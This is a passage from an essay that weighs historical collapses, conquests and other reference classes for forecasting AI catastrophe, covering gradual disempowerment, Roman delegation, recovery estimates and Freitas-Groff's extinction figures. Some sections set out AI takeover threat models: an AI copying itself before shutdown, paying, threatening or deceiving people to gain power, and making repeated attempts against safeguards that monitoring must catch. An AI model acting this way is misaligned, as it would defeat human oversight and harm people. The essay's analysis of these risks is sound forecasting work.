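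These reports show that the number of attacks, the initial failures in the formula, has risen. There is no sign yet that each attack spreads further, which would raise R. The British agency said that attackers were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

A series of outages in the same season is an even weaker parallel. Between November 11 and 17, faults disrupted Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

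AI has been finding security flaws quickly, and organizations are hurrying to repair them, which can itself cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to repairs of this kind, which would connect it indirectly to AI. If many organizations have to install urgent repairs at the same time, they could fail together even though none depends on another.

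Recent failures differ from the Bronze Age collapse mainly in recovery. Most of the computers that crashed in July 2024 were working again within about ten days because the companies still had staff, electricity and spare parts, whereas Greeks went without writing for about four centuries after the collapse. A failure of connected systems could become a collapse only if it lasted long enough to destroy the means of repair, and none of the recent cases came close to that.

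### Gradual disempowerment

The four mechanisms so far could all end in some kind of breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a catastrophe in which institutions keep working but stop serving people. The idea had reached the mainstream press by October 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) quoted a researcher who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

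Economies and governments serve human needs partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people to function matters more, though it is less visible. Companies, for example, serve workers and consumers partly because they need their labour and money. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy.

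Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, because their members can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work, a government could get its revenue from AI companies' profits and use machines to police the population. It would then have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

This could happen without a conspiracy. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that let faster AI systems decide, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. One institution would not necessarily protect people from the others. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to support the unemployed, people would still have an income, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

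Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but have less and less influence over what happens, and a more extreme one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some cannot afford basic necessities. The paper counts even the milder outcome as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

One argument is that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, because they still relied on people. Collapse was therefore a crude limit on how badly a state could treat its population. AI might remove that limit, and a harmful system could then last indefinitely.

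The main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or other resource revenue instead of taxes. Their citizens tend to have less political influence, and the rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But these rulers have still depended on workers and soldiers, as Iran shows. The shah had enormous oil revenues, but in 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. The monarchy might have survived if the oil fields and the army had been automated.

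However, resource revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was already an established democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that existing institutions can protect people's influence even when the government has another source of money. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Norway still needs people for nearly everything else.

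*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) examines one part of the argument, a ruler's dependence on subordinates. Competent officials and generals are useful but dangerous, so dictators often choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help dictators escape this tradeoff by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them. A system might flag a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. As his title suggests, Gunitsky doubts that this will work smoothly. He opens with a Stanisław Lem story in which a king merges himself with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams then plot against him.

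*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh's scenario and this one for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their power. But the change would probably provoke strikes, elections and unrest well before it was complete. Companies need functioning markets, power grids and courts to keep developing AI, and a serious political crisis could disrupt all of them.

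Turchin's theory gives a reason to expect such a crisis. His displaced lawyers are dangerous because they still have social power, while the people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario have lost theirs and are more like his horses. Both accounts could be right about different stages. The outcome would then depend largely on whether a backlash came while governments still needed people's cooperation, and on what it achieved.

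### Did Rome delegate its way to collapse?

*The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire* (Gupta, 2026) looks for precedents in the thinking, politics and fighting that Romans handed to others. The comparison with AI is natural because the Roman elite depended on other people's labour and skill for almost everything. *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”* (Barry, 2026) describes a senator's son who could not learn the alphabet and was given 24 enslaved boys, each named after a letter.

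Romans relied heavily on Greeks for intellectual work. Most doctors were Greek, as were many tutors, secretaries, accountants and architects. Traditionalists such as Cato the Elder objected to Greek medicine, but it was too useful to refuse. Julius Caesar gave Greek doctors citizenship in 46 BCE, and Augustus granted them tax exemptions in 23 BCE after one cured him. Gupta thinks this arrangement worked well for Rome because Romans kept control of the most important decisions, through the law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate.

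Gupta sees one serious harm. The Latin West gradually forgot Greek, and when it lost contact with the East, it lost access to the scientific and philosophical texts it had never translated. Western scholars later had to recover many of them through Byzantine and Arabic sources. Gupta concludes that delegating thought is safe as long as people can understand the work and redo it themselves. He worries that AI agents may come to communicate in formats that no human can read.

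The Roman evidence supports this conclusion only in part. Gupta cites a genetic study of 48 people buried around Rome in the imperial period, only two of whom resembled the region's Iron Age inhabitants. The study is strong evidence of migration, but it doesn't show who did the intellectual work. The line between Romans and Greeks also shifted. Ulpian, one of the greatest Roman jurists, came from Tyre, in what is now Lebanon. Over time, many of the people to whom Rome delegated work became Romans, with the same laws and much the same interests as everyone else. AI systems might not be absorbed into society this way.

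Gupta also writes that Romans cut down Greeks who became too powerful, citing Narcissus and Pallas, former slaves who helped run the emperor Claudius's government. But Claudius removed neither man, and Pallas helped shape the succession by backing the emperor's marriage to Agrippina, whose son Nero became the next emperor. Narcissus died soon after Claudius, and Nero had Pallas killed years later. Their deaths look more like the results of palace rivalry than of reliable supervision. The later change that Gupta describes, in which emperors gave such posts to Romans with public careers and reputations, is a better example of control.

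Gupta's second case is political, the change of Romans from citizens to clients. It resembles gradual disempowerment more closely in form. Augustus kept the Senate, the magistrates and the popular assemblies, but real power moved to the emperor, and in 14 CE elections passed from the people to the Senate. The cause was different, though. Citizens lost power after decades of civil war between generals, not because someone else could vote more efficiently. The western empire also lasted more than 450 years after Augustus took control, so the change did not lead quickly to collapse. However, ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), another essay on Devereaux's blog, points out that some Roman institutions were already dying before the final political collapse began.

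The military case best supports the worry about delegation. Emperors had always depended on the army. Lee's *Emperors and Generals in the Fourth Century* recalls the advice Septimius Severus reportedly gave his sons: "be harmonious, enrich the soldiers, and despise the rest". But in the late fourth century, generals in the western empire began to control emperors. In 375 the general Merobaudes helped put the four-year-old Valentinian II on the throne. When Valentinian grew up, he tried to dismiss another general, Arbogast, who refused to go. Generals dominated the western government for most of its remaining decades.

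Blaming the recruitment of foreigners, as some accounts do, is too simple. ACOUP's *The Queen's Latin or Who Were the Romans, Part V* (2021) explains that Rome had been bringing conquered peoples into its army and then its citizen body since its early days in Italy, and gained much of its military strength that way. The eastern empire also relied on professional generals, many of foreign origin, but it divided military power among several of them, and civilian officials regained the upper hand. The comparison suggests that delegating force was less dangerous than letting one person monopolize it. The power of the West's generals was probably a result of decline as well as a cause, because the loss of territory and tax revenue left emperors less able to pay for alternatives.

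An emperor who had come to depend on a general could not easily end that dependence. In 454 Valentinian III killed Aetius, who had commanded the western armies for two decades, and had no comparable general to replace him. Six months later two of Aetius's former followers murdered the emperor, and the Vandals sacked Rome less than three months after that.

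## How does an AI catastrophe differ from a historical collapse?

An AI catastrophe might not look like a past collapse, even if AI set off processes like those that weakened past societies. It could happen much faster, reach every country and involve an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it. Today's society also depends on electricity, fertilizer and other things that no ancient state needed, and people might find it harder to rebuild. Depending on the difference, relying on the historical record would lead us to overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI.

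### Speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, describes a scenario in which the economy grows normally until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Ollie Base's *Things usually end slowly* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such expectations with how long past empires and species took to decline.

For each empire, Base used encyclopedia articles to find when it last flourished and the earliest and latest dates that could reasonably count as its end. This gave a short and a long estimate of each decline. Most declines lasted decades or centuries, and rapid dissolution was clearly the exception. Base concludes that we should want very strong evidence before expecting a catastrophe to take only days or weeks.

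Base has low confidence in these findings and calls the starting dates probably the most ill-defined part of the analysis. The choice of date can greatly change the length of a decline. Measured to the fall of the last emperor, the western Roman Empire's decline took 76 years if the empire was still flourishing in 400, but about three centuries if its best days ended with the Antonine plague. Tainter's definition of collapse, which Roman also uses, requires the loss to be rapid, meaning within a few decades. A list of collapses that fit this definition would therefore show faster declines than Base's list, though they would still be very slow compared with Yudkowsky's scenario.

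Base also looked at the five great mass extinctions, which lasted from about a thousand years to 30 million years. This evidence is weaker because fossils are too scarce to show a decline that took months or years, and because a mass extinction can last for millennia even if each species disappears quickly. One reader of the post recalled graphs of whale and elephant populations that fell steeply once people arrived or invented a new way to hunt them.

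A forecaster can treat Base's record as a starting point and ask how much evidence would outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty past declines was over within a year. To reach even odds of a fast catastrophe, the forecaster would need evidence that is 19 times as likely in a fast catastrophe as in a slow one. Several readers thought modern technology already provides such evidence. Before 1945, for example, no weapon could destroy a city in an instant.

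Another reader suggested that some AI scenarios resemble coups, which are usually quick. In 960, Zhao Kuangyin seized the Chinese throne in only a few days. But a coup is fast because it takes over a government that already works. The comparison makes a rapid loss of control more plausible, but it doesn't show that society could break down as quickly.

Another reply is that people have time to deal with slow disasters, so the ones that happen will tend to be fast. If there are 90 slow threats and ten fast ones, and people stop 95 percent of the slow threats and half of the fast ones, then on average 4.5 slow disasters and five fast ones will happen, even though only a tenth of the threats were fast. This is a reasonable point, but Base's list consists of declines that people failed to stop, and most were slow. The reply works only if we are much better than the Romans were at dealing with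 gradual problems.

Base also found that declines have become shorter over time, and describes the data as weak but the trend as relatively clear. Possible explanations include closer contact between states, faster economic growth and faster wars. Better records may account for part of the trend, since historians can date the end of a recent empire more precisely, which shortens the longest plausible estimate of its decline. If the trend is real, an average over all of history overstates how long a decline would take now, though not by enough to reduce decades to seconds.

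People would probably have less warning of a sudden AI takeover than the historical record suggests. The danger may also be greater, because past governments often needed years to respond to a crisis. The British reforms that Hoyer and colleagues credit with averting disaster took decades. The record is a better guide to harms that build up, such as unemployment and distrust, because these still take time to change how people vote and work and whether they obey the law.

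### A collapse with no outside

After the Bronze Age collapse, Greeks eventually regained writing by adapting the alphabet that the Phoenicians had never stopped using. Some people may have left the failing cities of the southern Maya for the north, and Somalis in the 1990s could rely on food and money from abroad. In each case, people could turn to places that had not collapsed, but a worldwide collapse might leave no such places.

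An AI catastrophe would also have to be much larger than any collapse on record, though even a worldwide catastrophe could affect some regions more than others. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez defines civilizational collapse as a failure of nearly all the world's critical systems for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government. Her post *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* first considers a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings, roads and the climate unharmed. Most of the experts she spoke to thought critical systems might fail in some regions but were exceedingly unlikely to fail everywhere. Several academics in a Princeton research group on systemic risk were more pessimistic, because the world economy sacrifices robustness for efficiency.

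Rodriguez also explains why humanity as a whole has been hard to destroy. After a severe catastrophe, survivors would live in scattered groups, and a drought or epidemic that wiped out one group might not affect the others. The table divides eight million survivors, about 0.1 percent of today's population, into groups, each with an independent 99 percent chance of dying out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
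|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 people would be almost certain to leave no survivors, as the alarming last two rows assume. The table's weaker assumption, as she acknowledges, is that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If the same cold weather or disease threatened every group, the true chance of extinction would be higher than the table shows.

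Close connections can create shared dangers. Seth Baum gives the example of a deadly pathogen in prehistory in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022). It might have wiped out one isolated population and left no trace for archaeologists, whereas today it could spread by air travel. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of 80,000 Hours podcast interviews, nuclear security specialist Joan Rohlfing says that researchers have studied blast damage and nuclear winter, but almost nobody has studied what would happen if a war disabled power grids, banks and water supplies at the same time.

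The difference in scope therefore distorts estimates of both the likelihood and the severity of a collapse. A forecaster who applies the yearly risk for a single state to the whole world will probably overestimate how often civilization collapses, because many states would have to fail together. Regional cases will probably also lead forecasters to underestimate the consequences, because outsiders limited the damage or helped with the recovery in those cases.

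### A threat that can plan

Unlike a drought, which doesn't get worse when a king builds granaries, a capable AI system with aims of its own might respond to countermeasures, for instance by copying itself to other computers before its operators could shut it down.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised this point in an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord. To take control of humanity's future, a threat has to arise, spread across the world and then reach the people who remain. A disease has trouble with the last step because it doesn't seek out people who live in remote places or serve on submarines, but an AI system might.

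Ord sketches how such a system could gain power without robots. It might spread to millions of poorly protected computers and then get people to act for it by paying, threatening or deceiving them. Stalin and Hitler were single individuals who each came to command a large part of the world's military power, mostly by influencing other people. Ord imagines an AI system building something like a criminal underworld until it was as powerful as a nation state and almost impossible to eradicate.

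Planning also changes how much protection a safeguard gives. Suppose a safeguard fails against one attempt in 1,000. A system that can make 1,000 independent attempts without anyone noticing has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But people can also plan, by monitoring the system. If they have a 1 percent chance of detecting each attempt, and stop the system as soon as they detect one, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9 percent. Protection therefore depends heavily on monitoring, and a safeguard's failure rate in ordinary accidents is a poor guide to how it would perform against an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

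Rodriguez's reassuring calculation has the same limitation. Scattered groups are safer than one large group when droughts and epidemics strike them separately. If a hostile AI system were looking for survivors, scattering would protect only those it couldn't find or had no reason to pursue.

Past societies did face enemies who planned, such as the Vandals who took Carthage, so conquest may be a closer comparison for an AI takeover than drought. However, human conquerors had limits that an AI might not have. They had to feed their armies, and they usually wanted subjects who could pay taxes.

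An AI system with aims also need not want to kill anyone. Ord doubts that even an AI that went badly wrong would choose to make humans extinct, since they might be the most interesting thing it had access to. He would still count it as an existential catastrophe if people survived only to serve the system's purposes. In a 2025 update, he said that safety had benefited from luck, because developers found it easiest to train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, which taught it to imitate human values and reasoning. He was still very worried that companies would cut corners to win a race.

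If a takeover of this kind is possible, it would probably be harder to stop than the record of droughts, epidemics and failed harvests suggests. That record can't show whether AI systems will have hostile aims. Agency matters much less for harms that accumulate. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, no machine needs a plan, because the damage comes from many people and companies pursuing their own goals. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a machine with a plan either. Some people in these scenarios are hostile, such as the attackers who target power grids, but raiders and rebels also plotted against past states.

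### What a society depends on

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quantified the argument that natural disasters pose little risk because humanity has survived them for 200,000 years. Baum objects that the risk may have changed over that time, and that the relevant disaster may be a collapse of civilization rather than extinction. Civilization in any form has existed for only about 10,000 years, and in its present form for far less.

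Risk depends on the hazard (the source of danger), exposure (who is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly it would harm them). The hazard from asteroids and volcanoes is probably about the same as it was in the Stone Age, but exposure and vulnerability have changed enormously.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. The most famous one disrupted telegraph systems in 1859. Researchers have found evidence of even stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, which would have done almost no harm to people without electrical equipment. A storm like the one in 1859 might now damage power networks, satellites and pipelines, at a cost that some studies put in the trillions of dollars. By one estimate, such storms occur about once every 150 years. If each now had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of causing civilization to collapse, the yearly risk would be one in 3,000. Nobody could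 have inferred that risk from the thousands of years people survived before electricity.

Modern weapons add another kind of vulnerability, because a small asteroid that would once have done little harm could now conceivably start a nuclear war if mistaken for an attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counted seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space struck the Earth or its atmosphere and prompted some kind of military reaction.

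Vulnerability can also fall. Baum notes that medicine and public health have made some pandemics easier to control. A country suffering three bad harvests in a row, as the Hittites did, could now import grain by ship and rail. So the argument shows that past survival measures how well earlier societies coped with a hazard, not that we are more fragile overall. A forecaster therefore has to study the present society directly.

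AI is an even harder case than the ones Baum discusses, because both the hazard and the society have changed. Ancient states had no automated trading, computer-controlled power grids or hospitals that could lose their records to an attacker, so we can't learn from their lifespans how a society would cope with damage to these systems. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, similarly finds that outside threats such as asteroids are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but that the uncertainty about dangers people create is far greater.

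Florian Jehn accepts much of Baum's argument but thinks part of the historical record is still useful. In a 2023 post in *A living literature review on societal collapse*, he tries to identify when past societies became similar enough to ours to be worth comparing. He relies on a study by Peter Turchin and colleagues, who used the Seshat databank to measure the complexity of societies in 30 regions. They combined nine characteristics, including the use of writing and money, into a single score that captured 76 percent of the variation among the societies.

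In most regions complexity rose for one or two thousand years and then levelled off, often by about the year 1. Jehn infers that societies from roughly the last 2,000 years are a reasonable proxy for today's in much of the world, though some places, such as Upper Egypt, reached the plateau much earlier. This would rule out comparisons with hunter-gatherers but allow comparisons with Rome, the Classic Maya and the Chinese dynasties.

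The weak point is that the data stop at the industrial revolution. Jehn assumes that modern society is about as complex as the most complex premodern ones and calls this assumption "a big one". The levelling-off may also partly result from how the study measured complexity. For instance, once a society uses money, it can't score any higher on a question about whether it does.

Some of Jehn's other work gives a reason to doubt the assumption. He helped model a global catastrophe that cut farmers off from fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. In the model, yields fell by around 35 to 50 percent worldwide. Farmers would need animals to pull their ploughs, but most farmers in heavily industrialized regions such as central Europe no longer know how to work that way. Roman farming did not depend on industrial inputs, so a collapse could not disrupt it in this way.

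Jehn's defence is more convincing for patterns of human behaviour than for the rate at which states end. He thinks coordination problems, for example, are common to many periods. People in Rome and in modern capitals can both fail to act together when each would rather leave the sacrifice to others. An argument about how such failures weaken a state can still apply after the industrial revolution, but the number of states that ended per century before it probably can't.

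### Recovery

The archaeological evidence on recovery is fairly encouraging. In a later post, *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), Jehn summarizes a study by Philip Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to track human populations over the past 30,000 years. Every region they studied had repeated declines, but most populations recovered within 100 to 500 years, and the longest downturn lasted about 2,000 years. Populations that declined often tended to recover faster. Jehn concludes that modern civilization might recover slowly because it has had little practice.

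These populations were regrowing, not rebuilding an industrial economy. Jehn estimates how long it would take to do that from the very beginning:

- about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to established farming
- about 2,500 years from early farming to a complex preindustrial state
- about 500 years from there to an industrial economy

The total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming a favourable climate. Modern China cut the share of its workforce in farming from 80 percent to 25 percent in only about 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialized, and no such countries would exist after a worldwide collapse.

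Rodriguez thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe killed 99.99 percent of people, damaged infrastructure and cooled the climate for several years. About 800,000 people would remain, and they could live on leftover supplies for a year or more while they learned to farm and fish. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. As evidence against her view, she cites the Franklin expedition, whose men were fit and well supplied when they became stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s but died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

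If enough people survived, they would not have to start from nothing. In a rough draft on rebuilding industry, Rodriguez argues that books, tools, machines and the survivors' own knowledge would make recovery three to 90 times faster than humanity's first industrialization. Her best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years. The draft relies heavily on the research of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on restarting civilization, and Haydn Belfield, and on conversations with both.

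A shortage of natural resources could slow recovery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill expects humanity to recover even from losing 99 percent of its people, but worries that easily accessible coal is running out. Survivors might need it to industrialize before they could make solar panels or wind turbines. Metals could be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because cities and landfills already contain refined metal. Belfield discusses these resources in his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*.

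A larger uncertainty is whether industry would return at all. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it would probably begin again in a suitable climate, but the industrial revolution happened only once, in Britain. Song China and the Roman Empire had some of the same conditions, including growing trade and rising coal production, and economic historians disagree about whether either could have industrialized. Rodriguez estimates that if Britain was so lucky that only one history in ten would have produced an industrial revolution by now, the average wait after the start of farming would be about 90,000 years.

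Even so, she puts the odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent if natural extinction is the only thing that could prevent it. Her figure for that risk is one in 870,000 a year, the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from the survival of the genus *Homo*. A short calculation shows how much depends on it. If recovery and extinction each have a constant yearly probability, r and e, the chance that recovery comes first is approximately:

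r / (r + e)

With r at one in 90,000 and e at one in 870,000, survivors would have a 91 percent chance of recovering before dying out, even on the pessimistic view of the industrial revolution. But if they also faced another danger with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying them each year, their chance of recovering first would fall to about 10 percent.

Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it later with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. History is at most modest evidence that industrial civilization would return, because industrial civilization has never had to rebuild after a worldwide collapse.

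Whether any of this applies to an AI catastrophe depends on whether the AI keeps running. Today's systems run on chips from a handful of advanced factories and need a constant supply of electricity. If a catastrophe destroyed these and shut down the AI that caused it, survivors would be in much the same position as after a nuclear war or pandemic, and Rodriguez's reasoning would be relevant.

If hostile AI systems could keep their own power stations and factories working, a growing human settlement might compete with them for land or energy, or attract their attention. Recovery itself would then cause the extra danger in the calculation above, so the risk might rise as people recovered. Past population declines are almost no help in estimating the chance of recovery under those conditions.

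A takeover might also leave cities, farms and factories intact while people lost control of their future. Rodriguez's estimates leave out permanent dystopias of this kind. Conquered peoples have sometimes regained their independence when the states that ruled them fell, as Poland did in 1918 after more than a century of partition. They could outlast their rulers because human regimes run out of money, lose wars and quarrel over who should rule next. An AI system that could repair and copy itself might have fewer of these weaknesses, so we can't infer how long it would last from the lifespans of past empires.

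## Which reference class does AI catastrophe belong to?

An AI catastrophe could differ greatly from the fall of a state, so forecasters have also compared it to the extinction of animal species after humans arrived, inventions that people once feared, and the Spanish conquests in the Americas. These classes suggest very different probabilities, and none fits every kind of AI catastrophe. A class that resembles a sudden takeover may not fit harms that build up over decades, so a forecaster has to decide which catastrophe's probability to estimate before choosing a class.

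### One event, many classes

Every event belongs to many reference classes. The fall of the Aztec empire in 1521 was the end of a state, the conquest of a large power by a small force, and part of a period of devastating epidemics. Someone trying to predict it a few years earlier could have counted how often Mesoamerican states fell, how often foreign invaders succeeded, or how often new diseases brought down governments. These three rates would probably have been very different.

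The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, in 1949. Knowing how often an outcome occurred in a class doesn't establish whether that class is the right one to use. A forecaster also can't always combine the frequencies from two classes. For example, if 40 percent of large empires and 10 percent of states with healthy tax revenue end within a century (these figures are invented), that doesn't determine the chance that a large empire with healthy revenue will end within a century. If few states belong to both classes, the frequency among those few could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the narrowest class for an AI catastrophe is past AI catastrophes, and there have been none.

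Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a kind of frequency. These interpretations include the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, so a forecaster can't escape the problem just by calling an estimate subjective.

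*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It separates the metaphysical question of which class gives an event's one true probability from the epistemic question of which class a forecaster should choose. If people construct probabilities by building models, an event need not have one true probability. But the forecaster still has to choose a model. Forecasters would normally judge a model by its calibration, meaning whether events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about a tenth of the time, which nobody can check for AI catastrophes.

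*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) shows that someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does, can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem. Those tools can't solve it for an individual case, such as the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Six rivals and their numbers

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, is the most systematic comparison of rival classes. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is more capable than people. For each of six classes, Freitas-Groff looked for figures to use as a first estimate of how likely such AI is to cause human extinction, or of the share of humanity's resources it ends up controlling.

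The six include governments but not collapsed civilizations. Governments serve as examples of a powerful newcomer, because they combine many minds and so might count as more intelligent than any one person. The study examines how much they came to control rather than how often they fell.

The table gives two kinds of average for each class over a fifty-year period, with the lower one first.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
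|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0.5–6.7% | 0.01–6% |
| Past inventions | 2.8–3.9% | 9–14% (chance of transforming the world) |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.0004–0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20–29% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07–0.14% | 31–56% |
| Product defects | 0.06–2.3% | not estimated |

Each pair consists of an ordinary weighted average and a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the ordinary average is 5 percent, while the geometric mean is about 0.1 percent. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value.

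Across all the classes and ways of combining them, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages between 0.03 and 4 percent. AI's estimated share of the resources now available to humans ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. AI control of these resources would not necessarily be a catastrophe, because people might benefit from handing some of them over. Freitas-Groff expects the full existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to be between the two sets of estimates.

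The weights depend partly on judgement. Freitas-Groff began by weighting estimates equally, gave less weight to those that largely duplicated one another, and sometimes raised the weight of a class that seemed especially relevant. Displaced species received the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the other four classes received far less. He calls the study a "rough, non-academic exercise", and it contains some slips. For example, the weighted average for AI's share of the economy is given as 31 percent, but it can't be lower than the lowest estimate used, which was 34 percent.

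Within the class of displaced species, the estimated extinction rate varies 450-fold depending on which animals count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals (megafauna) died out shortly after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the rate is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. The average great ape species therefore wiped out about 6 percent of megafauna. Averaged over the roughly 450 primate species, the figure is 0.11 percent.

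Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. Humans caused hardly any extinctions in their first fifty years as a species, but AI might do as much computation in fifty years as all of humanity has done so far. He gave equal weight to the timescales based on calendar time and on computation.

The class of past inventions has a similar problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so he used the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that forecasters can apply to decades without a global collapse. With n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

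1 / (2 + 2n)

If a forecaster groups the inventions into about ten categories, the chance of extinction from the next one is 4.5 percent. If the forecaster counts roughly 90 inventions separately, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. Freitas-Groff thinks such figures are probably too high because they don't account for humanity's long survival.

The remaining reference classes are weaker. Asteroids and exploding stars don't pursue goals, so their record probably understates the danger from an AI system that does. The figures for existing AI systems extrapolate from a few recorded deaths to the death of eight billion people, using statistical distributions that failed every test of fit. Among products, 59 percent of car models have a recall within fifty years, compared with 0.02 percent of meat by weight, and it's hard to say which kind of recall is more like a dangerous flaw in an AI system.

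This study is more useful for showing how an estimate depends on the choice of reference class than for its averages. Someone who gives a high probability of extinction is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, since most of the other classes don't support a figure above a few percent. Defending a probability far below 0.1 percent requires explaining why AI belongs in the same class as asteroids.

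### Conquest

Conquest is another possible reference class. One important similarity to an AI takeover is that conquerors plan. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), an essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three cases from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, and captured him there. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

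Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes win control of a large region with only a modest advantage in technology and strategy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explains that he wrote the essay in response to an overly simple model in which a group can take over only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors were much weaker than that, but they exploited local divisions and ruled through captured or allied leaders. Kokotajlo suggests that AI advisers could similarly help one group of people defeat another and end up as the real rulers.

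Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, thinks it neglects disease. Smallpox killed Aztec soldiers and commanders and set off a civil war among the Incas before Pizarro reached their emperor. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, which Barnett attributes to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three histories of the period. He points out that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success. However, Albuquerque took ports rather than whole empires, so all the complete conquests among these cases involved epidemics.

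Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only convenient examples. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he started writing, and predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third. This is better than listing famous victories, but a base rate requires the failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survivors reached Mexico. Three successes would be a 30 percent success rate if there were ten comparable expeditions, but only 1 percent if there were 300. Kokotajlo's cases are good evidence that a much weaker party can take over, but they can't be used to estimate the probability.

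Lists of state endings mix conquests with every other kind of ending. A forecaster worried about an AI takeover would do better to study conquests separately, even though this leaves fewer cases.

### Reference class tennis

With so many classes to choose from, each side in an argument can always find one that supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in a 2012 online exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. They were discussing how much people could learn about the safety of advanced AI from experience with ordinary software, such as Google Maps.

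Yudkowsky listed three marks of the game:

- There are many possible classes, and each person has a different favourite.
- The new case is less like any of the past cases than they are like one another.
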